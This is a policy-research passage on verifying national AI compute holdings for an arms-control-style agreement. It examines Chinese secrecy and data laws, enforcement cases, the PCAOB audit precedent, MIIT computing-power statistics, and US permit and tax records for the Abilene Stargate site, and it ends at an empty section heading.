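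China's revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect in July 2023. Its best-known change is to the definition of espionage in Article 4. NCSC (2023), the U.S. government's counterintelligence center, warned in a bulletin that the definition, which used to cover state secrets and intelligence, now extends to any documents, data, materials or items related to national security interests. The law does not define those terms, and NCSC thought this could create legal risks for foreign companies, journalists, academics and researchers.

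NCSC's summary, written to warn Americans, omits that the article is limited to people who steal, pry into, buy or unlawfully provide such material. Someone in Washington who reads a public tender is not obviously doing any of these, but a consultant in Shanghai who pays a telecom engineer to describe a server hall might be, even if nobody marked the information secret. The law also lets state security officers inspect electronic devices, and Article 33 lets them stop a suspect from leaving the country.

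In April 2026, the Chinese government published Decree 834, a separate regulation on supply chains. Its Article 13 forbids anyone to collect supply-chain information in China in violation of Chinese laws and rules. This affects attempts to track chips from the factory onward, because they depend on asking suppliers what they shipped and to whom. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* argues that the article creates no new ban, because it applies only to collection that already breaks another law. GvW Graf von Westphalen (2026), a German law firm, agrees but warns companies not to dismiss the risk of breaking another law, because the Counter-Espionage Law and the data laws are so broad. Both are probably right. Supply-chain audits that were legal before the decree remained legal, but suppliers' lawyers gained another reason to refuse them.

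Audit papers, the files in which an accountant records how it checked a company's books, have had their own rules for longer. They can include contracts, customer lists and asset counts. Article 177 of the Securities Law, as revised in 2019, bars foreign regulators from investigating directly in China and bars anyone from sending securities-related documents abroad without permission. Rules from 2023 require a company listed overseas to get approval before it gives its auditors state secrets or work secrets. Audit papers produced on the mainland must stay there unless officials approve their transfer.

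### The cases of 2023

In March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. That summer, the Beijing statistics bureau found that Mintz had carried out 37 "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval. It confiscated the income from them and fined the firm, taking about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) in total. Authorities released the last of the five employees in March 2025.

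The published penalty against Mintz rested on the rules for surveys, and the raid came more than three months before the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect. Outsiders should therefore be wary of predicting enforcement from the text of the newest law. A foreign institute that hired a Chinese consultancy to survey data-center managers about their chips could face the same charge as Mintz, even if nothing in the survey was secret.

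Capvision, an expert network, arranges paid conversations between investors and people who know an industry. In May 2023, state television showed security officers searching its offices and accused it of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information. According to the broadcast, Capvision had received more than $70 million from hundreds of foreign companies between 2017 and 2020, and a court had sentenced one of its experts, a researcher at a state-owned company, to six years in prison. Capvision promised to put national security first.

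This case bears more directly on compute, because an analyst who wanted to know whether a building held 4,000 chips or 20,000 might well have called a former employee through an expert network. Such calls still happen, but experts from state companies have good reason to decline them.

Neither case shows that officials punish people for counting chips, and there seems to be no public case that does. Chinese officials also have real grounds for some of these actions, since a state employee who sells defense information would go to prison in most countries. But the cases affect far more people than those detained, because a manager who has watched the Capvision broadcast will refuse outsiders' questions even when it is unclear whether the law forbids answering them.

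Exit bans have a similar effect. Chinese authorities can stop a person from leaving during a criminal investigation, a civil lawsuit or a state security inquiry, and the person sometimes learns of the ban only at the airport. In 2025 China barred a US-based Wells Fargo banker from leaving, and its foreign ministry said she was involved in a criminal case. The bank suspended travel to China. None of the known cases concerned compute, but an agreement would need to assure inspectors that they could leave the country.

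### What researchers can and cannot open

In the spring of 2023, several Chinese data services cut back access for users abroad. CNKI, the country's largest academic database, suspended foreign access to dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data. Wind, which sells financial data, stopped giving some overseas clients details from the company registry. Commercial services for looking up a company's shareholders also became hard to reach from outside China.

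Press reports at the time linked the restrictions to studies by American research centers, including CSET, which had used Chinese records to describe military purchases of AI. If those reports are right, each use of an open Chinese record to accuse a company or justify an export control gives officials a better reason to close it to outsiders, including verifiers.

They have left a good deal open:

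- The national company registry still shows a company's legal representative, registered capital and, often, its shareholders, though access from abroad is unreliable. Researchers could use it to connect a leasing company to a defense group.
- Government agencies still publish tenders. The PLA also kept publishing its own after the 2023 restrictions, as CSET's later work on them shows.
- Companies listed in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Hong Kong publish annual reports, with figures for capital spending and sometimes for server purchases.
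- Local environment bureaus publish assessments of construction projects, after removing trade and state secrets. The assessment for a high-voltage substation can give its location and capacity, which helps if the substation feeds a data center.

In 2026, C4ADS used government documents to describe the military customers of China Telecom Xinjiang, even though Xinjiang is one of the most tightly policed regions in China. The claim that Chinese sources are no longer available to outsiders is therefore too strong.

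Records stay public where somebody in China benefits from publishing them, such as a military buyer that needs suppliers or a listed company that needs investors, so they are not a random sample. If a state-owned institute built an army cluster from its own budget, with equipment from a sister company, the cluster might not appear in any of these records. The operators of China's fastest supercomputers, who have little need for outside investors, have already stopped submitting their machines to the public rankings.

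Access can also change without warning. A researcher who downloads 3,000 tender notices this year cannot assume that next year's will be available, and a gap in the series could mean that purchases fell or that someone changed a website. A verifier who takes missing records as evidence that no clusters exist could therefore accept an incomplete declaration.

### Why China says it needs these laws

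The official justification for secrecy begins with foreign spying. In *保守国家秘密,没有 “局外人”*, an article for China's annual national security education day, Ren Kai (任凯, 2026) complains that some officials leak secrets through carelessness and a few sell them to foreign intelligence agencies. Ren argues that secrecy work must extend wherever national security does. He lists the Party's long-term hold on power first among the things secrecy protects, ahead of national security and the people's happiness.

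China presents the 2026 supply-chain rules as a defense against foreign pressure. People's Daily Online's *Industrial, supply chain rule enacted* refers to what it calls a unilateral American blockade on China's access to advanced chips, and quotes a Shanghai lawyer who describes the regulation as partly a way to respond in kind. The Data Security Law has broader stated aims, including promoting the use of data and protecting citizens' rights.

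The complaint about foreign pressure has some merit when it comes to compute. American researchers used Chinese records to argue for tighter chip controls. A company that told a foreign analyst exactly how many NVIDIA chips it had, and where it bought them, might see its supplier sanctioned a few months later. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should make this easier. American companies also keep much of the information about their data centers confidential.

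But reasons like these explain secrecy toward a rival better than secrecy toward a treaty partner. If China joined an agreement to limit AI development, it would benefit if other countries believed its declaration. Its government could then decide that it would gain more by disclosing some chip counts than by keeping them secret. It made a similar decision about audit papers in 2022.

### How American inspectors saw the audit papers

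The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is an American regulator that inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. A 2002 law requires it to inspect foreign auditors too. For more than a decade, China refused to allow these inspections, citing sovereignty and state secrecy, while its companies continued to raise money in New York.

Then in 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted that it had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bans trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB has been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later reduced the limit to two years. Well over 100 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings.

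In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry, but the two sides described it differently. The PCAOB said it could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete papers, keep the information it needed and interview the staff. The Chinese regulator said the Americans would obtain papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. Both accounts can be true if the Americans chose the files and Chinese officials handed them over, which seems to be roughly what happened.

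More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong in autumn 2022. They inspected four audits by KPMG's mainland partnership and four by PwC's in Hong Kong. They could read some material, such as personal information, but not take copies of it. In seven of the eight audits, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That December, the PCAOB declared that it had full access. A year later it fined three Chinese audit firms a total of $7.9 million, partly because more than 1,000 PwC staff had cheated on internal tests.

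So the inspectors obtained real files and found embarrassing information in them. The PCAOB kept its access after the first visit, inspecting more firms in 2023, and as of 2025 it had not issued a new finding that China was obstructing it. Such a finding would restart the countdown to delisting, so China still has a reason to cooperate.

China did all this without repealing any law, and the Data Security Law was already in force when the inspectors arrived. Because Hong Kong is legally separate from the mainland, officials had to approve the transfer of the papers there, which the law allows them to do. In early 2023 the securities regulator also dropped an older rule that required Chinese officials to lead any on-site inspection. This is good evidence that China can relax its secrecy restrictions when its leadership wants to.

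There are several reasons not to expect the same result with compute, the most important being that companies could opt out of inspection by delisting. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing reasons that included cost and low trading volume. Whatever their motives, the agreement covered only companies that stayed listed, so a company with sensitive files could leave to avoid inspection. A compute agreement could not allow this, because an army cluster that withdrew from inspection could still train models.

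The PCAOB's task was also narrower. It tested whether eight audits were sound, and it already had the list of companies from the stock exchanges, so it didn't have to find any that nobody had told it about. The files were commercial, so the episode didn't show whether China would open a document that the Central Military Commission had classified.

China gave way because its companies would otherwise have lost access to American capital. The United States could impose that loss by itself, with little damage to its own security. It is doubtful that other countries could make a comparable threat over AI chips, particularly as China makes more of its own. Hong Kong might also be harder to use as a middle ground again, because it tightened its own protection of state secrets in 2024, as Winston & Strawn describe.

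### What a treaty inspector would need

Suppose China joins an agreement and an inspector visits the two-tenant site where an army institute secretly uses Hall 2. Her requests would fall under different laws and need approval from different officials.

| Request | Chinese rule | Who could lift the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of the chips in Hall 1 | Data Security Law, Article 36, or the rules on important data | The competent authority or the Cyberspace Administration |
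| The capacity of every declared site in the country | State Secrets Law, Article 36, if the combined list is secret | The agency that classified the list |
| Entry to Hall 2 | State Secrets Law, Article 40, if the hall is a secret site | The responsible department, probably a military one |
| An interview with a former engineer from the army institute | State Secrets Law, Article 46 | The institute or its superiors |
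| A private conversation with a local consultant | Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4, if it touches national security | Nobody, in advance |

For most of the items in the table, approval by the Chinese government would be enough. The first sentence of Article 36 of the Data Security Law provides for China to handle foreign requests for data under the treaties it has joined, and the version in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) agrees. An inspection agreement could use this provision or include its own exemptions. The legal objection to inspection is therefore weaker than it looks, because the Chinese government could choose to allow most of what the law restricts.

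A standing exemption would be much more useful than case-by-case approval, because approval takes time. In the example, Hall 2 holds 500 servers. If a crew can remove 50 a day, it can empty the hall in ten days, while an inspector waits three weeks for a permit. The exemption would also have to bind the military. If the securities regulator or the Cyberspace Administration could promise access only to what it controls, the army could still classify Hall 2 on the morning the inspector arrived.

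Exempting inspectors from China's secrecy and data laws would not restore the access that outside researchers have lost. Inspectors would need leads to find undeclared sites, and many of those leads would come from tenders, company records and people willing to talk. China could meet every obligation to inspectors at declared sites while closing its tender archives and prosecuting consultants. Inspections would then make correct entries easier to confirm, but the loss of outside sources would make omissions harder to find.

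The exemption would also have to protect the Chinese employees who answer inspectors' questions. The five people police detained at Mintz were local staff, and the Data Security Law allows fines on individual managers. Employees don't have the diplomatic immunity that a foreign inspector can have, and they stay in China after the inspection, so they will say as little as they can if they aren't sure the law protects them.

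## What do China's official computing-power figures count?

Under the State Secrets Law, a combined list of China's data centers could be secret even if each entry is public, but the government publishes a national computing-power total several times a year. The latest is 2,592 exaflops (EFLOPS) of "intelligent computing power" (智能算力), the official term for capacity suited to AI, at the end of September 2026. A spokesperson for the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced it in October, according to ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026).

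If the total is right and measures computing power at 16-bit precision, China has the equivalent of about 2.6 million H100s. But officials announce it without a breakdown by site, chip or owner, so outsiders can compare it only with other totals. Outsiders also have to choose those totals carefully, because officials have changed what they count since 2020.

### Who plans, pays, builds and reports

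East Data West Computing (东数西算) is a central-government program, launched in 2022, that steers data centers toward eight national hubs. Four hubs are near the coastal and southwestern cities where most users are. The other four are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, where land and power are cheaper. By March 2026 the eight hubs held more than 80% of China's intelligent computing capacity, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. A hub can cover a whole province or several, so this figure gives only a rough idea of where the capacity is.

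| Level | Plans | Pays | Builds | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | The state planning commission and the National Data Administration choose hubs, and MIIT sets capacity targets | Leaves most investment to companies | Seldom builds directly | MIIT and the National Data Administration publish national totals |
| Provinces and cities | Local targets and industrial parks | Subsidies, vouchers and investment funds | State-backed companies, often with a telecom operator or a chip supplier | Local totals, often without the precision |
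| Companies | Their own sites | Their own capital and loans | Telecom operators, cloud companies and developers of data centers | Data for government monitoring platforms |

MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), projects 3.8 trillion yuan (about $566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. The figure covers telecom operators and larger internet companies, and includes communications networks as well as data centers. The plan calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 AI chips or more, and sets a computing-power target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030.

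City governments compete for the resulting projects. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, according to Lian (2026) on the national statistics bureau's website. This includes 50 million yuan for "computing vouchers", which help customers pay for computing time. The city also has a 3-billion-yuan industry fund and aims to become a "world computing valley".

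Many of the local "intelligent computing centers" that came out of such efforts are small. In *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute, writes that training a large general model takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips with a speed measured in exaflops. It says a center with around 100 petaflops (0.1 EFLOPS) is enough to adapt a small model or run a finished one. At 16-bit precision, 100 petaflops is the output of about 100 H100s, so a declaration limited to clusters of thousands of chips would omit centers of this size.

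### The official series

| Date | EFLOPS | What officials counted | Precision | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 135 | All computing | Probably 32-bit | – |
| End of 2023 | 230 | All computing in data centers | Probably 32-bit | – |
| End of 2023 | 435 | All computing equipment shipped over six years | Probably 32-bit | – |
| June 2025 | 788 | Intelligent computing | 16-bit | 0.80 million |
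| December 2025 | 1,590 | Intelligent computing | Presumably 16-bit | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Intelligent computing | 16-bit | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Intelligent computing | Presumably 16-bit | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Intelligent computing | Presumably 16-bit | 2.62 million |

The table does not show 19-fold growth since 2020, because its early rows measure something different from the later ones. The 2020 figure of 135 EFLOPS comes from a white paper on computing power that CSET translated, and it covers ordinary servers as well as AI hardware. Intelligent computing made up just over 40% of that total, or about 55 EFLOPS.

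CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025) reports 230 EFLOPS in data centers for 2023 and 435 EFLOPS in equipment that manufacturers had shipped over six years. The shipment total includes servers in offices and laboratories, and perhaps some that owners have already retired. It had grown by 44% in a year, which implies about 302 EFLOPS for 2022. Growth from 135 EFLOPS in 2020 to that level would be about 50% a year, close to the rates CAICT reported at the time, so the 2020 figure probably counted shipments as well. An official could have reported either the larger or the smaller total for 2023 without lying.

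The numerical precision used in these early figures has to be inferred. About two-thirds of the 435 EFLOPS was intelligent computing from 1.14 million AI servers, or about 250 trillion operations per second per server. A server with eight of NVIDIA's older A100 chips performs about 156 trillion at 32 bits and 2,500 trillion at 16 bits. The average fits 32-bit counting much better, unless most of the servers were very weak.

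MIIT's 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS in total by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for intelligent computing. When 2025 ended, the ministry announced 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, about 15 times as much. An H100 is also about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32. The match is partly luck, since other chips have other ratios, but it suggests that China roughly met its target as measured at 32 bits and that most of the apparent overshoot came from switching to 16-bit figures.

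### Growth or another change of definition?

The official total more than doubled, from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 1,882 EFLOPS in March 2026. If MIIT had switched from 16-bit to 8-bit figures during that time, the total could have doubled without any new chips.

MIIT's own wording makes that unlikely. At a press conference on 21 April 2026, vice-minister Zhang Yunming gave the total as "1882 EFLOPS（FP16）", as reported in *China Electronics News* (2026). FP16 is the usual label for 16-bit numbers. The June 2025 figure was also 16-bit, but news reports often omit the label. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) leaves it off the June figure of 788 EFLOPS, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) leaves it off the April figure.

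The ministry also treats the series as continuous. Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* that the June 2026 figure was up 177% on the year, which matches the rise from 788 EFLOPS. ITHome's report gives annual growth of 146% to September 2026, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025.

With that extra data point, we can calculate that China added about 270 EFLOPS in the third quarter of 2025, 540 in the fourth, and then 290, 300 and 410 in the first three quarters of 2026. The apparent increase in the fourth quarter of 2025, equivalent to 540,000 H100s, is unusually large. Companies may have rushed to finish projects before the end of the year, or the ministry may have started counting sites that already existed. In April 2026 Zhang still listed extending automated monitoring to the whole country as a future task, so monitoring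 coverage was growing at the same time as the total.

Two other sets of figures offer a partial check:

- **Racks.** China had 10.85 million standard racks in use in June 2025, according to Huanqiu, and 13.73 million at the end of the year, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Chinese statistics usually define a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts of equipment, so the additional racks could hold about 7.2 gigawatts. The 802 EFLOPS that China added in those six months would need about 1 gigawatt if it came from H100 servers, and more with less efficient chips. The growth would fit into the racks, but so would growth several times as large.
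- **Market research.** The research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur publish their own series. Gu, a Chinese journalist, reports their figure of 725 EFLOPS for 2024 and a forecast of 1,037 for 2025. Their latest report forecasts 2,576.5 for 2026, up 87.9%, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. This implies that they now put 2025 at about 1,371 EFLOPS, a third above their forecast and 14% below the ministry's figure.

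IDC and Inspur are only partly independent, since Inspur sells AI servers and benefits from reports of fast growth. Still, their series would probably not rise so steeply if the ministry had only changed its units. Most of the increase since June 2025 probably comes from new hardware, and an unknown share from wider coverage.

### What 1,882 EFLOPS means in chips

An H100's peak speed is about 0.99 petaflops at 16 bits without sparsity, so 1,882 EFLOPS equals about 1.9 million H100s. If the total were an 8-bit figure, it would equal only 0.95 million, because an H100 reaches 1.98 petaflops at 8 bits. The total is labeled FP16, which supports the higher estimate, but the ministry doesn't say whether it counts peak speeds with sparsity. If it does, the estimate also falls to 0.95 million.

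The number of physical chips is larger because many of China's chips are slower than an H100. The same 1,882 EFLOPS would take about six million A100s. Inspectors who expected 1.9 million chips and found six million might wrongly suspect a violation.

China's share of Epoch AI's worldwide total would be about 13% using the higher conversion and 6% using the lower one, ignoring differences in date. Both figures are compatible with estimates from Stanford University and other analysts, cited in The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, that the United States holds 50% to 75% of global capacity. CAICT's blue book gives China a larger share, 31% of the world total for 2023, because it also counts ordinary servers. Estimates based on chip sales and production are a more independent check on the Chinese total, but they have large gaps too.

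### "6,000 times" and the TOP500

The Star's article, which comes from the South China Morning Post, compares the 1,882 EFLOPS with China's machines in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It finds a ratio of more than 6,000, which implies that China's listed machines added up to about 0.31 EFLOPS, and it raises the possibility of a "dark pool" of computing power. The article itself concedes that the two figures are not directly comparable. They differ in at least four ways:

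- The TOP500 uses 64-bit numbers, and the ministry uses 16-bit ones. The article estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would shrink to between 120 and 230 at 64 bits. Even 120 may be generous. On the H100's standard 64-bit speed, the result is about 65, and many AI chips are far worse at 64-bit work than the H100.
- The TOP500 ranks machines by their measured speed on a benchmark, while chip makers' peak speeds assume that every part of the chip is always busy.
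- The TOP500 lists individual machines. The ministry adds up AI hardware in data centers across the country, most of which could never work together on one problem.
- Operators choose whether to submit a machine, and companies with AI clusters rarely bother.

Changing the precision alone reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between 200 and 730. The same method would also imply a dark pool in the United States, though nobody concludes that the country is hiding thousands of supercomputers. Half of Epoch AI's worldwide total is about 7,400 EFLOPS at 16 bits, or 4,100 times the speed of El Capitan, the American supercomputer that led the ranking in November 2025.

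The TOP500 supercomputer ranking is more useful as evidence about disclosure. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, says Chinese institutions were once keen to take part. He told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that they had stopped submitting their most advanced machines as tensions with the United States rose and Washington tightened export controls. In November 2025, the fastest Chinese machine on the list ran at less than 0.1 EFLOPS, compared with about 1.8 for the US machine El Capitan.

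In June 2026, China returned to the ranking with LineShine, a 2.198 EFLOPS machine. It was about seven times as fast as all the Chinese machines in the earlier comparison combined. If the newspaper had repeated its calculation that month, the ratio would have fallen from 6,000 to about 870, even though China's AI capacity had grown in the meantime.

As with the audit papers in 2022, the change came from somebody deciding that disclosure was worth more than secrecy, not from the law. But a government that wants prestige will show its fastest machine first, so readers can't learn anything from LineShine's appearance about the machines that operators still keep off the list.

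### How the national total could be wrong

#### Planned capacity

Announcements about Chinese data centers often mix existing capacity with planned capacity. In August 2026, Envision, a Chinese energy company, opened an AI campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, whose reported size of 2 gigawatts is its planned capacity. China Mobile, a state telecom operator, has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). At 1.45 kilowatts of total site power per H100, 7 gigawatts would supply about 4.8 million H100s, nearly twice the official national total. Most of that capacity is presumably not running yet.

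It is unclear whether the national figure includes planned capacity. The ministry's statements describe racks as "in use" (在用) but give computing power only as a "scale" (规模). Liu (2026), in *一季度数字产业收入增长12.9%*, uses the same terms for March 2026, reporting 14.45 million racks in use and a scale of 1,882 EFLOPS. The difference in wording may only be official style. The five-year plan doesn't settle the question, because it gives neither scope nor precision for computing power, though a note to its table of targets explains which companies the investment figure covers.

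#### Idle centers

In June 2026, 71.4% of racks in China's computing facilities were in use, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026). CAICT's 2025 report finds that utilization varies widely between AI centers and falls short at those built by local governments and state investment platforms. Racks in use can also hold idle chips, so the share of chips doing useful work may be well below 71%.

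Counting idle chips is correct if the aim is to declare hardware. An agreement that limited AI development should count them, since a developer could rent them next month. However, idle chips make it harder to check a declaration against power use. A center with 5,000 idle chips draws much less power than its declaration would suggest, so an inspector might wrongly conclude that the chips were somewhere else.

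#### Double counting

Suppose a city's investment company owns 2,000 chips, a telecom operator runs them and a cloud company resells the computing time. If all three report the capacity as their own, the total will count 6,000 chips. Automated monitoring of each building should prevent this triple counting, but it is harder to prevent when companies report the figures themselves.

Local totals don't help find such errors, because they often don't state the numerical precision used. Hohhot, a city in Inner Mongolia, claims 125 EFLOPS, of which 96% is intelligent computing. Jiangsu, one of China's richest provinces, has 284 data centers and 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Hohhot may have nearly twice as much as Jiangsu, given the policy of building data centers in the west. But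 if Hohhot counts at 16 bits and Jiangsu at 32, Jiangsu could easily have more. Adding the two figures to check the national total could therefore mean adding different units.

#### Reasons to inflate and to hide

Local officials have good reason to overstate their computing power. Hohhot's ambitions depend on its reputation for capacity, and the 2023 action plan set annual national targets through 2025, which gave everyone below the ministry a number to reach. The 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS will have the same effect.

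Other parties have reasons to report too little. A company with NVIDIA chips obtained despite American export controls may prefer to leave them out. The army has no obvious reason to give a civilian ministry any figures. MIIT doesn't state whether its total includes military clusters or machines that internet companies keep for their own use.

The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the national total, so the total is more accurate than the entries behind it. If cities exaggerate by 300 EFLOPS and companies conceal 300, the ministry will publish a correct total from a list with hundreds of errors, and inspectors would need the list as well as the total.

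An agreement that capped each country's compute would also give the cities that now exaggerate a reason to report less. Suppose the ministry then corrected its data and honestly declared 1.3 million H100-equivalents, after publishing figures that implied 1.9 million. China's rivals would want to know where the other 600,000 had gone, and the ministry would find it hard to prove that the earlier figures were exaggerated.

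### Could this system produce a declaration?

China is building a national computing network (全国一体化算力网) that is meant to let customers in one region use spare capacity in another. To do this, officials have to find out where the capacity is, so the network is also a rough registry. It has several overlapping parts, which cover very different shares of the total:

| Function | Date | Capacity covered | Share of the national total |
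|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to the national monitoring and dispatch platform | March 2026 | 1,370 EFLOPS | About 72% |
| Available for central dispatch | December 2025 | 110 EFLOPS | 7% |
| Gathered on MIIT's computing-internet platform | September 2026 | 362 EFLOPS | 14% |

The first row, from CGTN, is the most important for a declaration. In March 2026, about 510 EFLOPS of capacity, equivalent to more than 500,000 H100s, was not connected to the platform. Officials had still counted this capacity in the national total, so they must have learned of it another way, perhaps from company reports. At a conference in September 2026, MIIT announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide. China Daily's report doesn't give the share of capacity now connected.

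The low share of computing power available for dispatch matters less, because a state can know about a cluster without being able to send work to it, and an inspector needs only that knowledge.

MIIT's computing-internet platform, which assigns identifiers to computing resources, sounds closest to a registry of chips, but the identifiers can't correspond to high-end chips. The platform had issued 11.98 million of them by September 2026, according to *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026), from United Daily News. Dividing 362 EFLOPS by that number gives about 30 trillion operations per second per identifier, which is 3% of an H100. The identifiers may label ordinary processors, or small slices of computing time that operators sell. The platform could also leave out the army and companies that train models on their own chips. The action plan behind it, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to connect "public" computing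 power by 2028, which seems to mean capacity offered to outside customers.

China probably has most of the information it needs to declare its sites. The monitoring system covered 1,129 facilities at the end of 2025, Global Times reported, so its operators must know where these are and whom to contact. MIIT has also counted 52 facilities that had more than 10,000 AI chips each in June 2026, according to CCTV News. A list of those 52 therefore very likely exists, and the ministry could turn it into a declaration of large civilian sites within months.

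A declaration of chips would take much longer. Nothing in the published figures suggests that any agency collects chip types or serial numbers, and speed in EFLOPS is a poor substitute because one H100 is almost as fast as three A100s combined. The figures also don't show who owns or uses the hardware. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s is about 0.016 EFLOPS, which is far too small to notice in a national total with the errors described above. The Central Military Commission would have to supply the military entries.

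The Chinese government therefore seems to know a good deal about its large civilian sites, less about the chips inside them, and perhaps little about small clusters. Outsiders can't use a national total to check whether the government is telling the truth, because they can't trace the total to any building.

If the ministry published the list of 52 sites, foreign analysts could compare it with satellite images and their own records, and could ask the ministry to explain why a large site they knew about was missing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection reliable above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is hiding the site, and many of the 52 are above that size if their chips are mostly as fast as H100s. It is uncertain how much of China's compute the list would cover. With exactly 10,000 H100s each, the 52 sites would have 514 EFLOPS, or about a quarter of the ministry's June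 total. With 10,000 A100s each, they would have 7% of that total, and with 50,000 H100s each, they would exceed it.

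## What do filings, permits and contracts reveal in market economies?

The American government publishes no national computing-power total like MIIT's, but researchers can often work out how much compute a particular American data center has. They can do this because the companies that build it have to file papers for reasons other than reporting compute, such as getting a tax break or running diesel generators. Researchers have to find several of these papers, often filed under different names, and combine them with satellite images and company announcements.

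One of the best-documented large clusters is Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. According to Baxtel's *Lancium*, an entry in an industry directory, the energy company Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, and the developer Crusoe leases the land and builds the data centers.

### Land and tax agreements

The public record of the site begins in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021) reported that Lancium and its customers would invest $2.4 billion over 20 years on about 800 acres. The city annexed the land, and the city and county approved tax abatements, which reduce a company's property tax. These records did not show that the site would become an AI cluster. Even after Crusoe announced a 200 MW data center there, Texas Standard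 reported that the site's final purpose and layout were still unclear.

A company that wants a tax break has to accept some public disclosure. Texas law requires a city or county to give 30 days' notice before it votes on an abatement, and the notice must include the applicant's name and the project's estimated cost. The Texas Economic Development Council (2025) describes new abatements as a key part of securing the expansion at Abilene. Local officials also advertise such projects. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) lists an investment of $47 billion for eight buildings with 4 million square feet. That is about 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate of the capital cost, and the agency has little reason to choose a low figure because it is promoting the project.

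The contract behind a tax break can be public too. Haskell County posted online the 33-page *Tax Abatement Agreement* for another Crusoe site in Texas. The company that signed it is "Haskell DC Owner, LLC", and the agreement covers the possibility that lenders and investors will acquire interests in the project. Readers need other documents to find out who is behind that company.

### Air permits

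Backup generators pollute, so most American data centers need an air-quality permit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts permits among its most useful sources, because they give the number and size of the generators and often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Applicants have to file these documents with a regulator, which has to let the public see them.

In January 2025, Abilene DC 1, LLC applied for an operating permit for the "Longhorn Data Center". The application, available from the Texas environmental regulator, TCEQ (2025), lists ten gas turbines and 18 diesel generators. The diesel generators total 43.5 MW, while the site's first two buildings alone have 206 MW of IT power (electricity for servers and networking). A researcher who used the diesel capacity to estimate the size of the site would have underestimated even these two buildings by a factor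 of almost five. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity at the largest AI sites is increasingly below peak demand. The turbines provide most of the on-site power at Abilene. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, puts their capacity at 360 MW, based on permit documents.

Meszaros (2025), in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, then told the regulator on the new owner's behalf that the permit belonged to the "Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association". The association's contacts use Crusoe email addresses. When Crusoe later applied for more turbines, the law required a summary for the public. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* gives the site's coordinates and the tons of each pollutant per year, but does not state power in megawatts or identify a tenant.

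The campus has at least five names. Lancium calls it the Clean Campus, the city's agency calls it Project Radiance, and OpenAI calls it Stargate. It appears as Longhorn Data Center in the air permits and as Project Plaid in a state building register. Coordinates and addresses are often the only way to tell that the documents describe the same place.

Permit applications can go unnoticed. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* found that Crusoe first got permission for its turbines and 62 diesel generators through minor permits, which require no public notice or comment period. At least 38 data centers in Texas have used such permits since 2024. More than half of them gave regulators emission estimates just under the level that would have triggered a fuller review. One near San Antonio received permission to emit 99.8 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, against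 a threshold of 100. If compute declarations had a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a number of sites would probably stay just below it, at 9,900 for example.

### Building and power records

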